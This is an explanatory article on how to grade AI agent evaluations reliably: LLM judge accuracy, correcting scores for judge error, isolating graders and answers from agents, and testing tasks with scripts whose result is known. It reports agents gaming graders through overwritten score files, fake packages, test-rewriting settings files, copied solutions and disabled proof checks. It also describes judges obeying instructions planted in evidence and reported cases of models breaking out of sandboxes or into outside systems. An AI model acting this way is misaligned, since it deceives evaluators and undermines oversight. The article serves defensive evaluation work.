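With e = 0.05 and 25 steps, the judge would stop 72 per cent of faultless runs. Office tasks usually contain one to three steps that change records, and checking three steps at the same error rate would stop 14 per cent. But checking only those steps would miss errors that don't affect the records, such as choosing the wrong park, which might appear only in the agent's answer.

Which screenshots the judge receives matters for the same reason. A judge given only the last one can't see the map with the closer park, and a judge given a hundred may overlook it. Choosing screenshots by relevance helps only if the decisive one is included. In *OSReward*, increasing the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen changed each judge's accuracy by two or three points but didn't consistently improve it.

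Finally, a judge may follow instructions that appear in the evidence it is grading. A language model receives its grading instructions and the evidence as one stream of text, so a sentence in the evidence can act as an instruction. In the hotel task, the judge may read a ticket description that the agent wrote. If the description says that a supervisor has confirmed the booking and no further check is necessary, the judge may skip the check. The agent may write such a sentence without intending to mislead the judge, because it resembles an ordinary support note. Such text can also come from a website or a simulated customer.

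Marking the evidence as untrusted and telling the judge to ignore instructions inside it may help, but this depends on the judge following that rule. Giving the judge less of the agent's text is safer. If the question is whether the closing message mentions availability, the judge needs only that message, not the ticket. Code can check the booking separately, so a run with a missing preference still fails even if the judge obeys instructions in the message.

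The tester can measure the remaining weakness by taking runs that the judge correctly failed, adding a harmless sentence that claims approval, and counting how many verdicts change. These altered runs should be part of every later test of the judge.

### Two comparisons with human labels

AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 transcripts from five web benchmarks, produced by agents based on four language models. Six experts labelled whether the agent in each run succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself. A second expert labelled part of the set and agreed with the first on success in 89.3 per cent of cases. Lù and colleagues tested 12 LLM judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based checks against these labels.

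Precision is the share of passes that are real successes. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real successes that the grader passes.

| Grader | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 83.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o with the accessibility tree | 69.8 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the final screenshot | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL with the accessibility tree | 64.3 | 89.8 |
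| NNetNav, an earlier judge that reads summaries of page changes | 52.5 | 82.4 |

None of the 12 LLM judges reached 70 per cent precision, so more than 30 per cent of the runs each one passed were actually failures. The rule-based checks had higher precision, but they rejected 44 per cent of the successful runs. In one task, the expected answer was "Acadia National Park", and the check rejected an agent that gave this answer in a full sentence.

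That example is a failure of string matching, which WebArena Verified has since tried to fix. It doesn't show that checking stored records would miss as many successes.

Both kinds of error can change a ranking. On WebArena, the experts found that GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3 per cent of runs and Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3 per cent. Their success rates were 25.6 and 29.5 per cent under the rules, and 50.0 and 52.6 per cent under the GPT-4o judge. Both grading methods therefore put Qwen2.5-VL ahead, although the rules underestimated both agents and the judge overestimated them.

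The judges were much worse at finding side effects. When Lù and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with different kinds of evidence, only about 7 per cent of the runs it flagged for side effects had any. Comparing the database before and after the run is better suited to detecting them.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people labelled every run by six agents. The paper's judge, WebJudge, lists the task's key requirements, selects relevant screenshots and then gives a verdict. It ignores the agent's closing message because such messages often contained invented claims.

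WebJudge, using o4-mini, agreed with the human labels on 85.7 per cent of runs, compared with 78.7 and 79.5 per cent for two earlier judges using the same model. The earlier judges' agreement fell sharply as runs became longer, while WebJudge's stayed fairly high even at 80 steps.

An agreement rate can make a judge look better than it is. Four of the six agents succeeded on about 30 per cent of the tasks, so a judge that marked every run by those agents as a failure would agree with people about 70 per cent of the time.

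An LLM judge can also nearly match the human success rate while misgrading many individual runs. On 300 tasks, WebJudge reported a success rate of 30.0 per cent for an agent called SeeAct and human labels gave 30.7 per cent, but the two agreed on only 85.3 per cent of runs. WebJudge passed 21 runs that the human labels marked as failures and failed 23 that they marked as successes, so the errors almost cancelled out in the total. Anyone who used the 90 runs that WebJudge passed as training examples would include those 21 failures.

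Newer models are better judges, but not in every setting. The most accurate judge in *OSReward*, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7 per cent of all runs. Its accuracy fell to 69.7 per cent on 284 difficult runs, most of which the human annotators had disagreed on. A majority vote among the three best judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the three tended to make the same mistakes.

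### The Universal Verifier

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a more elaborate judge that Microsoft Research developed and tested with Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents. The Universal Verifier divides its work into many model calls:

1. A model writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so it can't adapt them to what the agent did.
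2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and the verifier keeps the most relevant ones for each.
3. A model scores the criteria from the agent's text and actions, and later scores them again with the screenshots. A difference can expose a claim that the screen doesn't support.
4. A separate check looks for side effects, such as a product that the agent added to a cart without being asked.
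5. A last call decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The verifier returns a process score for how well the agent worked and a separate verdict on the outcome. If a login page stops a careful agent, the agent can get full marks for process even though the task failed. This helps a tester find runs that failed because of the environment. But the method needs many model calls, with 65 for one typical run of 47 screenshots.

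Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 runs, and annotators working for Browserbase labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web tasks. The table shows the false-pass rates in per cent, including those of two older judges, both with their original models and with the Universal Verifier's model.

| Judge | Microsoft set | Browserbase set |
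|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10 | 28 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22 | 40 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7 | 26 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1 | 8 |

On the Microsoft set, the newer model accounts for much of the fall in false passes. But the Universal Verifier's design also helped, because with that model the older judges missed 44 and 57 per cent of real successes, compared with 32 per cent for the verifier. The 1 per cent figure is probably optimistic, because the developers used the same 140 runs to improve the verifier.

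The Browserbase result has a different weakness. The annotators first labelled each run without seeing the verifier's verdict, then could revise their labels after seeing the verdict and its reasons. The main comparison uses the later labels.

| | Labels made before seeing the verdict | Labels made after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's κ | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Successes the verifier missed | 62% | 35% |
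| Failures the verifier passed | 5% | 4% |

Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's conclusion that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other holds only for the later labels. On the earlier labels, the annotators had a κ of 0.57 with each other but only 0.39 with the verifier.

Of the 34 outcome labels that annotators changed, 33 moved towards the verifier's verdict. Some of these changes were clearly corrections. For example, one annotator had passed an agent that was looking for the cheapest used Porsche meeting certain conditions, then changed the label after reading in the verifier's explanation that a cheaper one was on the screen. But people may also give in to a detailed explanation that is wrong, and the experiment doesn't show how often that happened. A third group that saw explanations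 for both possible verdicts would have helped to tell such cases from corrections.

About a quarter of the verifier's passes are false, even though its false-pass rate is low under both sets of labels. The published figures for the earlier labels imply that about 28 per cent of the runs succeeded, so the verifier passed about 11 per cent of all runs correctly and nearly 4 per cent wrongly. The later labels give about the same share of passes that are false.

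Fara-7B scored 74.6 per cent on the WebVoyager benchmark under WebVoyager's own judge, but only 37.9 per cent under the stricter Universal Verifier. The true rate probably lies between them, because WebVoyager's judge passes many failed runs and the Universal Verifier rejects many successful ones. The Universal Verifier uses only screenshots and the agent's actions and text, so it would still pass a run if the screen looked right but the system had never saved the changes.

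### Correcting a score for judge error

If a tester knows how often a judge errs, they can estimate the true success rate from the observed one. The earlier formula for a grader that makes mistakes, S = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)a, already links the two, with S as the observed rate and p as the true one. A judge's sensitivity is 1 − f, where f is the share of real successes that it rejects. Its specificity, the share of real failures that it fails, is 1 − a. Solving for the true rate gives

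true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 90 per cent of successful runs (a sensitivity of 0.9), fails 80 per cent of unsuccessful ones (a specificity of 0.8), and passes 48 per cent of runs overall. The agent's true success rate is (0.48 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.7, or 40 per cent. Of every 100 runs, 36 are correct passes and 12 are false ones, so a quarter of the passes are false. If the agent succeeded only 10 per cent of the time, the same judge would pass 9 successes and 18 failures in every 100 runs, and two thirds of its passes would be false. A judge's passes can therefore be much less reliable on hard tasks, where successes are rare, than on easy ones.

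The corrected rate is only as reliable as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity used to calculate it. If the tester measured specificity on 100 failed runs, the real value could easily be between 0.72 and 0.88. The true rate in the example could then be between 32 and 46 per cent, and this range leaves out any uncertainty about sensitivity or the observed rate. The range is wider when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

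Both error rates also depend on the runs. In *OSReward*, Claude Opus 4.8 had a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.89 on the full set, but both were about 0.70 on the difficult runs. Of the difficult runs, 30 per cent were real successes, but the model's results imply that it passed about 42 per cent. A tester who corrected that figure using the error rates from the full set would get 39 per cent, which is still nine points too high. Error rates estimated from one agent's labelled runs may likewise be wrong for another agent, especially if one writes more confident messages.

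The correction fails when developers optimise an agent against the judge. Training rewards whatever the judge passes, including failures that look like successes. As the agent produces more of these, the judge's specificity falls, but the formula still uses the old value.

Suppose the agent in the example still succeeds 40 per cent of the time after training, but its failures have become more convincing, so the judge's specificity on its runs has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4. The judge now passes 72 per cent of runs, and the formula with the old specificity gives an estimated success rate of 74 per cent, almost double the real one.

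Selection can have this effect without any training. Suppose a developer lets an agent try a task eight times and keeps an attempt that the judge passes. If every attempt fails, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of being passed by the judge anyway, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 per cent. In practice a judge often makes the same mistake on different attempts, so the chance may be lower, but it will still be well above 20 per cent. The same thing happens more slowly when engineers keep only the changes to a harness that raise the judge's score.

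The tester can still use the formula by having people label new runs from the optimised agent and estimating both error rates again. These labels must stay out of training, and the tester has to repeat the process after each training round. A check on stored records gives an earlier warning, provided the developers never use that check as a reward. If the judge's pass rate rises and the check's pass rate doesn't, the agent is probably learning to satisfy the judge.

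### Where a judge is the right grader

Judges do best when the question is narrow, because a small factual question leaves less room for error than a verdict on a whole run. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks that span several Windows programs, asks its judge about single checkpoints within a run. On 518 checkpoints from 100 tasks, the judge's agreement with two human annotators was κ = 0.87. Many of the disagreements arose because another window hid the relevant part of the screen. The tasks differ from those of the Universal Verifier, so the two κ values aren't directly comparable.

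A judge is the right tool when the question concerns meaning, people have tested its answers, and it can see the relevant records. In the hotel task, the judge decides only whether the closing message warns that the quiet room isn't guaranteed. If the tester also wants to know whether the message describes the change correctly, code should fetch the stored booking and give it to the judge with the message, so that the judge can't skip the lookup as it did with the full-screen video.

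Before using the judge, the tester can collect 100 messages that meet the requirement and 100 that don't. The second group should include confident messages that leave out the warning, because judges most often pass failures like these. Two people label the messages without seeing the judge's answers. The tester then calculates the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and repeats the test whenever the judge's model or instructions change. It is better to let the judge answer "unclear" and send those cases to a person than to force a guess.

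A judge can also help find faults in code checks. *OpenComputer* uses one this way while building tasks but doesn't let it set the final score. Sun, Yu and colleagues looked at 81 recorded runs on which VeriCUA contradicted the benchmark's label. A second model, which saw neither verdict, agreed with VeriCUA on 51 of them. This gives the builder a short list of runs to examine, though it doesn't prove that the 51 labels were wrong.

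On a live website, the tester usually can't read the stored records, so an LLM judge working from screenshots may be the only practical grader besides a person. The tester should publish the uncorrected pass rate together with the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and state whether the people who labelled the runs had already seen the judge's verdicts.

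## Keeping the grader and the answers out of the agent's reach

Stored records are better evidence than a screenshot only if the agent could not have tampered with them or with the program that checks them. The trust boundary separates data the agent could have influenced from data it could not. Everything on the agent's side is an unverified claim, including the output of tests that ran on the agent's machine, because the agent could have changed the tests, the program that runs them or the file that holds the result.

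An agent's claim that it has completed its work can be poor evidence even without tampering. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine models on 69 programming projects, each divided into 5 to 15 steps. The grader failed 57 per cent of the steps that agents reported as complete without naming a shortcoming, compared with 65 per cent of all steps.

### Where the boundary runs

| | Coding task | Web task |
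|---|---|---|
| What the grader judges | The source files the agent changed | The records on the website's server |
| Claims | Test logs, result files, compiled programs and installed packages on the agent's machine | The page in the browser, data stored by the browser, the agent's closing message |
| What the grader can trust | A stored original of the project, the hidden tests, the program that compares the answers | The server's own log of requests, the expected records, the program that compares the two |

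The agent also wrote the source files, but the grader can use them as evidence of what the agent wrote. To determine whether the code works, the grader has to run its own tests.

A website's server records are good evidence of what an agent did if the agent can change them only by using the site. The replica sites in REAL keep their data in the browser instead. An agent that only clicks and types has to go through the site's code to change that data, but one that can run its own scripts in the browser could change it directly. To test such an agent, the builder would have to move the records to a server.

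### A safe grading sequence

| Step | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the agent and every program it started | A program still running in the background changes the files or the score | The agent loses unsaved work, and the grader has to restart any service the tests need |
| 2. Copy out only the expected artefact, such as the changed source files | Altered tools and packages reach the grader | The task has to define the submission, and useful changes outside it don't count |
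| 3. Load the artefact into a clean environment the agent never touched | Leftovers on the agent's machine affect the tests | Every run needs a second environment and time to rebuild the program |
| 4. Run checks the agent never saw | The agent tailors its work to the test cases | The builder has to write more tests and make sure the instructions cover what they require |
| 5. Read the result through a channel the submitted code cannot write to | The submitted code reports its own success | The builder has to keep the submitted program apart from the one that scores it |

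Zeng and colleagues developed much of this sequence by attacking their own graders. In one attack, a background program overwrote the score file and the step passed. The graders now work on a copy of the agent's files in a separate container and rebuild the program from source. They run it under an ordinary user account that cannot read the expected answers or write the score. They also end the agent's processes before computing the score. Because they grade a copy, the agent can keep using the original files in the next step.

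SWE-Bench Pro shows why steps 2 and 3 matter. Its original harness graded each run in the container the agent had just used, and restored the test files but not the programs that ran them. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could get full marks by replacing one of those programs, without editing any source code. Some of the models they tested did something similar when they couldn't download a package, making a fake one outside their patch (the changes they submitted). All of these runs passed in the agent's container and failed in a clean one.

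Leftovers in the agent's container can also make correct work fail. In 13 runs, an agent rebuilt a component with one version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, and the grader crashed because it used a different version. Dan and colleagues had graded these runs in the agent's container, and using a clean one would probably have avoided the crash. In their main evaluation, whenever the agent's container and a clean one gave different results, they graded the patch twice more in clean containers and took the majority result.

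Step 4 catches mistakes as well as cheating. In one of the Multi-step SWE projects, an agent wrote a program that lays out web pages. The program passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. Only 2 public tests covered such elements, compared with 22 hidden tests. But hidden tests can be unfair when they require something the instructions don't mention. Dan and colleagues found 141 SWE-Bench Pro tasks where this was the main fault.

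The grader also needs a rule for tests that don't finish. Zeng and colleagues give zero if the program doesn't build, if fewer tests run than expected or if grading exceeds its time limit. This keeps an agent from passing by preventing the tests from running, but it also counts machine failures against the agent. To check for a machine failure, the tester can grade the reference solution on the same machine. If that fails too, the machine is probably at fault, and the tester should repeat the grading.

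### The SWE-bench case

SWE-bench's grader applies the agent's patch to the project in a container, restores the test files on a fixed list, and runs the tests there. An agent therefore gains nothing by editing the listed files. But Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that the grader left in place any files the agent had added, including settings files that the testing program loads automatically. Such a file can contain code that changes the reported result of every test. Because the grader accepted the output from that same container, an agent could pass almost every task by adding one short file, without fixing anything.

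A clean container alone would not have stopped this, because the added file is part of the patch and goes into the container with it. Step 2 would have stopped it if the grader had accepted only the source files the task needed and discarded settings for the testing program. But the builder would have to know every file the testing program loads, and some tasks may legitimately require changing one of them.

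Step 5 is the more general fix. A separate program can send inputs to the submitted code, collect its answers and compare them with the expected ones. The submitted code can still return wrong answers, but it can't change how the grader scores them. Many existing tests would need rewriting because they call the submitted code in the same process that records the result. Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by testing each program from outside, for example through its command line or the files it produces.

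Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the SWE-bench Verified grader, then searched the patched grader for flaws again. The original trick no longer worked, but others did. The researchers concluded that further patches can't fix a design in which the agent's code and the grader run in the same process.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a task that did have a separate grading environment. The agent had to prove a theorem in a language that a computer can check. The grader rebuilt the submitted proof from scratch, but the agent's file contained a setting that switched off part of the checking, so an invalid proof got full marks. The builder has to lock such settings on the grader's side and reject submissions that try to change them.

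Zheng and colleagues also estimated how much each of six protections would achieve by itself. For 178 task packages in which people had confirmed at least one case of reward hacking, they worked out which routes each protection would have closed.

| Protection | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Separate grading environment | Closes the routes in 82 to 95 per cent of affected packages, for four kinds of flaw |
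| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Achieves most of the same effect on leaked answers and tests |
| Ordinary user account for the agent | Closes about half of the leaks and half of the routes for tampering with the grader |
| Read-only task files | Closes about a third of the routes for tampering |
| Limits on low-level system functions | Closes 2 per cent |
| No network access | Closes 2 per cent |

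The four kinds of flaw in the first row are exposed answers or tests, agent control over the grader's files, undeclared material that reaches the grader, and a score read from a place the agent can write to. None of the six protections helped when the grader treated a crash as a pass or when its checks did not capture the task. The estimates are probably too high because they assume that an agent blocked from one exploit does not find another. The figure for network access is low because most of the exploits in these packages were local. Blocking the network matters far more when solutions are online.

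### Answers within reach

CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, distinguishes grader gaming from solution contamination, in which the agent finds information that gives away the solution. The grading sequence does little about contamination, because a copied solution is still correct. In one task that Zheng and colleagues studied, the agent had to match records belonging to the same customer. One agent did so from the records, while another downloaded the hidden answers from the benchmark's public repository and converted them to the required format. Both got full marks. The files they submitted didn't show how they had got the answers, so the tester would need a record of network traffic to tell the two agents apart.

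A task's own files sometimes contain the answers. In one Multi-step SWE project, the submitted program read the expected outputs from the grader's folder during grading and passed 62 of 133 cases. The task's instructions can also reveal too much, as Dan and colleagues found in 22 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The builder should keep the reference solution and hidden tests out of the agent's environment and load them for grading only after the agent has stopped. The submitted program must not be able to read them during grading either.

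When a coding task starts from an old version of a real project, the repository's history may also contain the later fix. IQuest-Coder-V1's developers claimed 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench, but according to Wang and colleagues the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the project history. Product Hunt's *IQuest Coder* page lists a score of 76.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. If that is the score with the later history removed, the model lost only about 5 points, although the copied answers had made up about 20. It could then solve most of those tasks without copying, as happened when Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub.

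Later history can remain after a branch is deleted because Git, the software most projects use to record their history, keeps old and new versions in one store, as Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?*. A branch is a name that points to a version. Deleting the branch removes the name, but the version stays in the store until Git cleans it up, and by default the clean-up keeps recent material. The builder should therefore export only the history up to the task's starting version into a new repository, then check that it contains nothing later. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI removes all history after the date of the original bug report and blocks network access.

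Installed software can give hints as well. Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with AI agents, describes a task about a bug in jq, a program for processing data. The container already had a fixed version of jq, whose behaviour could reveal that someone had solved the problem. Builders can avoid this by installing only software that existed when the bug was reported.

Agents with open network access can find the solution online. Cursor reports that Claude Opus 4.8 Max found the published fix on the web in 57 per cent of the runs it reviewed, and found it in the project's history in 9 per cent. But when Dan and colleagues left the network open, only 32 of 642 Claude Opus 5 runs contacted a code-hosting site, and 25 of them downloaded the task's own project. The models and tasks differed, so neither result is a general rate. NIST, the agency that includes CAISI, cites a test by Scale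 AI in which models performed about 15 per cent worse when they could not reach Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks.

Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that after the company cleaned the local history, its agent looked for the solution on GitHub, and that blocking GitHub proved harder than expected. Instead of blocking individual sites, Dan and colleagues allowed connections only to the model's own service during the run. They reopened the network for grading because 32 tasks download software while the tests run. The submitted code also runs then, with the network open, so installing the software in the grading environment beforehand would be safer.

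Removing every answer doesn't stop agents from looking for one. Gui gave several models 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, with no network access and no later history in the repository. Nearly every model still searched for the solution, mostly on the hardest tasks. Some of these searches may have been ordinary work. Gui counts listing installed packages among the most serious attempts, but an engineer repairing a build might do the same. Gui thinks models learned to search this way in training environments that leaked answers, but the experiment did not test this.

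A model may also remember the fix from training. Changing the tests guards against this, much as varying the starting state does. For example, Zeng and colleagues alter the amounts in public tests for the Ethereum blockchain, so an agent that memorised the published outputs fails the altered versions.

### Measuring the effect of a locked evaluator

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested two protections separately and together. The agents had to improve a machine-learning model by editing its code, and the program that measured the model's accuracy was in the same folder. An agent could raise its score by changing that program or by training the model on the test data. One protection computes the score with an untouched copy of the program kept outside the folder. The other blocks access to the test data during training.

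Scripted attacks used both routes, with 120 runs for each model under each arrangement:

| Protection | Tampering with the evaluator | Using the test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeded in every run | Succeeded in every run |
| Locked evaluator | Never succeeded | Succeeded in every run |
| Test data denied | Succeeded in every run | Never succeeded |
| Both | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |

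Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents whose only instruction was to improve the score. These agents tried to change the evaluation in half of the runs, but none of the attempts succeeded once the evaluator was locked. None of these agents tried to use the test data, so these runs alone would not have revealed that it needed protection. The scripted attacks showed that an agent could get to it.

The rate of one half is not a good guide to current models, because the experiment covered three tasks and two small, old models (TinyLlama and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters). It pooled two agent designs, which may have behaved differently. It also counted any edit to the evaluation program as an attempt, including edits that may have had an innocent purpose.

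Locking the evaluator increased the median running time by about 25 to 31 per cent for these agents. For a scripted agent that made no changes, using both protections added only about 2 per cent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations and checks that active agents trigger, so builders should measure the slowdown with real agents. Even a 31 per cent slowdown is reasonable for a published comparison, because a score the agent can rewrite is little use.

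### Who built the judge and who runs the test

A judge outside the agent's reach can still make the same mistakes as the agent. In the Multi-step SWE runs, tests that an agent wrote for itself often confirmed its misreading of the requirements. A judge based on the same model may misread the requirements in the same way, so it is better to use a model from a different family, ideally from another developer.

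How much this helps depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Suppose an agent checks its own work and accepts 10 per cent of its failures, and a judge also accepts 10 per cent of them. If their errors are independent, 1 per cent of the failures get past both, but if the judge accepts half of the failures that the agent accepted, 5 per cent do. Errors can overlap even between different models, as they did among the best judges in *OSReward*, so the tester should measure the overlap on runs that people have labelled. The judge also needs its own connection and access key, which the agent can't change, so that nothing in the agent's environment can redirect the judge's requests.

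The organisation running the test can also bias the result without falsifying anything. A developer testing its own model chooses the harness and the number of attempts, and has more reason to investigate unfair failures than false passes. If it repairs only the tasks its model failed, that model's score rises relative to other models' scores, even if every repair is correct.

The choice of models used to check a benchmark can have a similar effect. In one of their audits of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues looked for unfair tasks among those that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had failed. That audit would have missed a test that unfairly rejected only another company's model. Their other audit and a final review of all the tasks reduce this problem, since neither depended on which models had failed.

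An evaluator with no stake in the score is preferable, though few evaluators are entirely independent. Some sell data or software to developers, and others depend on developers for early access to models. A developer's own result is more credible if the developer publishes the grading code and the grade for each task, and an outside group repeats the test.

### Secret or public tests

The agent must not see the hidden tests during a run. Whether to keep them from the public as well is a harder question.

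Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, deliberately or by accident. It also keeps the answers off the web, where an agent with network access might find them. But it doesn't protect a badly designed grader. The added file in the SWE-bench case changed the reported results, so it could make tests appear to pass even if the agent had never seen them.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, so everyone has to rely on the benchmark's owners to find and admit them. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks and estimated that about 30 per cent were broken. OpenAI has a stake in the scores, but others could check its findings because the tasks were public. Another group used public reports and outside audits to correct 102 tasks.

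Builders can get much of the benefit of both by publishing the grading code and keeping only the test inputs secret. Zeng and colleagues do something similar in tasks where the agent has to make a program faster. Their graders generate new inputs for each grading and change them for every speed measurement. Before they started changing the inputs between measurements, a program that stored its earlier answers appeared to run 194 times faster on one function, compared with 38 times for the reference solution.

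This works only if a program can compute the correct answer for each new input. If people must write every test by hand, the builder can keep a private set for the main score, publish a sample, and let an independent reviewer inspect the rest. Once the builder retires the private set, publishing it would let outsiders check the old scores.

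## Testing the environment with runs whose result is known

A grader can give wrong grades even if no agent can tamper with it. Before evaluating any agent, the builder can check for such faults by running scripts whose correct grade is known. If a script gets the wrong grade, the fault lies in the script, the task, the environment or the grader, because no agent took part.

### Four scripts for every task

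| Script | What it does in the quiet-room task | Correct grade | Likely cause of a wrong grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Adds the preference, solves the ticket and warns that the room isn't guaranteed | Pass | Nobody can complete the task as set up, or the expected records are wrong |
| Do-nothing agent | Ends the conversation at once | Fail | The starting state already contains the result, or the grader treats missing evidence as success |
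| Nearly right solution | Does everything except solve the ticket | Fail | The grader doesn't check the ticket |
| Second correct solution | Opens the ticket first and words the warning differently | Pass | The grader accepts only one route or one wording |

*VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well language models write graders, explains why a builder needs several kinds of script. A grader that passes everything grades the reference solution correctly, and one that fails everything grades the do-nothing agent correctly. A grader that accepts only the reference solution grades both correctly, so only a second correct solution exposes it. Chen also uses a script that sends every message the agent should send but changes no records, which catches graders that rely on the agent's messages.

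A script can also get the right grade for the wrong reason. In *GameEngineBench* (2026), where agents complete unfinished game projects, the starting project must fail on the behaviour that the builder removed. If it fails because of a configuration error, the result doesn't show whether the tests detect the missing behaviour, so the builder has to check which test failed as well as the grade.

The reference solution should do only what the instructions ask, because one that does more can hide a mismatch between the instructions and the grader. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the instructions told agents to reach a certain score but the grader required them to exceed it. A reference solution that went well beyond the stated score would have passed. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) guards against this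 by solving each case as the specification describes and recording the accuracy actually reached. It reports 28 grader faults, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. All but one of the faults were first blamed on the model.

### What nearly right solutions reveal

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the official graders of several benchmarks with scripts of this kind. For 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, they generated the scripts from the reference solutions. They removed a step or slightly changed a value to make a nearly correct solution, and added a harmless lookup to make a second correct one.

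The grader scored every script correctly on 89 tasks. On another 33, it failed the do-nothing agent but passed at least one nearly right solution, and on average it rejected only 53 per cent of such solutions. The reference solutions for the remaining 24 tasks changed nothing in the database, and the do-nothing agent got full marks on 23 of those tasks, much as empty replies had passed in τ-bench.

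No grader in this test rejected a second correct solution, but these solutions varied only mildly, by adding an extra lookup. A solution that uses different tools or reaches another acceptable result would test the graders harder, but somebody usually has to write it by hand.

Even carefully written tests can accept incomplete work. The tests in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, are meant to accept any program that works as requested. Zhang, Bai and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from each reference patch, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one incomplete patch still got full marks. Removing single lines instead raised the count to 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the missing line was only a comment or documentation.

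On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 reference solutions that had been cut or altered. Inspection showed that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement. A person therefore has to check any nearly right solution that passes.

Each requirement needs at least one script that breaks it. To find gaps, the builder can remove one check at a time from a copy of the grader and rerun all the scripts. If no grade changes, none of the scripts tests that check. For example, removing the ticket check would change only the grade of the script that leaves the ticket open.

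Chen tested his own checks the same way, by planting faults in three graders. The checks caught 54 of the 57 faults that demonstrably changed a grader's behaviour. They missed a grader that hid its own errors and, in a further test, one that was too lenient about numbers. Scripts with values just inside and just outside the permitted tolerance can catch the second fault. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tried such values on the LLM judge for MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark that allows an error of 5 per cent. The judge rejected values 4 per cent off on 100 of 500 tasks and accepted values 6 per cent off on 40.

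### Tasks that nobody can solve

A passing reference solution proves only that the task was solvable on that machine on that day. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues ran the reference solutions for 66 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, 22 failed the tasks' tests and 10 produced no verdict. One more environment didn't build. The cause may have been their machines rather than the benchmark, but any agent tested there would not have passed those tasks either. Epoch AI runs only the 484 of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure.

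Tasks can also become unsolvable after release. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, although its builders had reviewed it extensively. In 43 per cent of the faulty tasks, something outside the task had changed, such as a software package or a website. Language models used as auditors often disagreed about which tasks had this fault, so the researchers relied on rerunning the reference solutions. A builder can schedule these reruns every week.

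The repairs helped some agents more than others. Based on the trend across 19 agents, an agent that scored 60 per cent before the repairs would score about 64.5 per cent afterwards. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 scored over 7 points above the trend and rose three places in the ranking, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the faults had mainly lowered the stronger agents' scores.

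The agents' results can also point to a broken task. According to Anthropic, when a leading model fails all 100 of its attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for odd patterns. An easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible, and agents that succeed only on hard tasks may have found a shortcut.

Unsolvable tasks lower scores, and an agent can pass one only by taking a shortcut. Training on such a task therefore rewards only the shortcut.

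Anthropic reports that training environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour when they allow cheating or can't be solved without it. The evidence is more direct for environments that allow cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of them, and in simulations the model broke out of its sandbox and tampered with its own reward. The experiment didn't separately test tasks that can't be solved without cheating.

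Testing can also be risky. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a configuration error that made a cyber task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt triggered a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

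This is a single case, and AISI doesn't report how the same model behaved on a working version of the task. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some cyber tests, so impossible tasks aren't the only cause of cheating. But running a reference solution beforehand takes little effort and would probably have exposed the error.

Agents also need a permitted way to stop. In the fourth incident Anthropic found in its old evaluations, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A tool for reporting that a task is impossible would give an agent an alternative and alert the builder to the fault.

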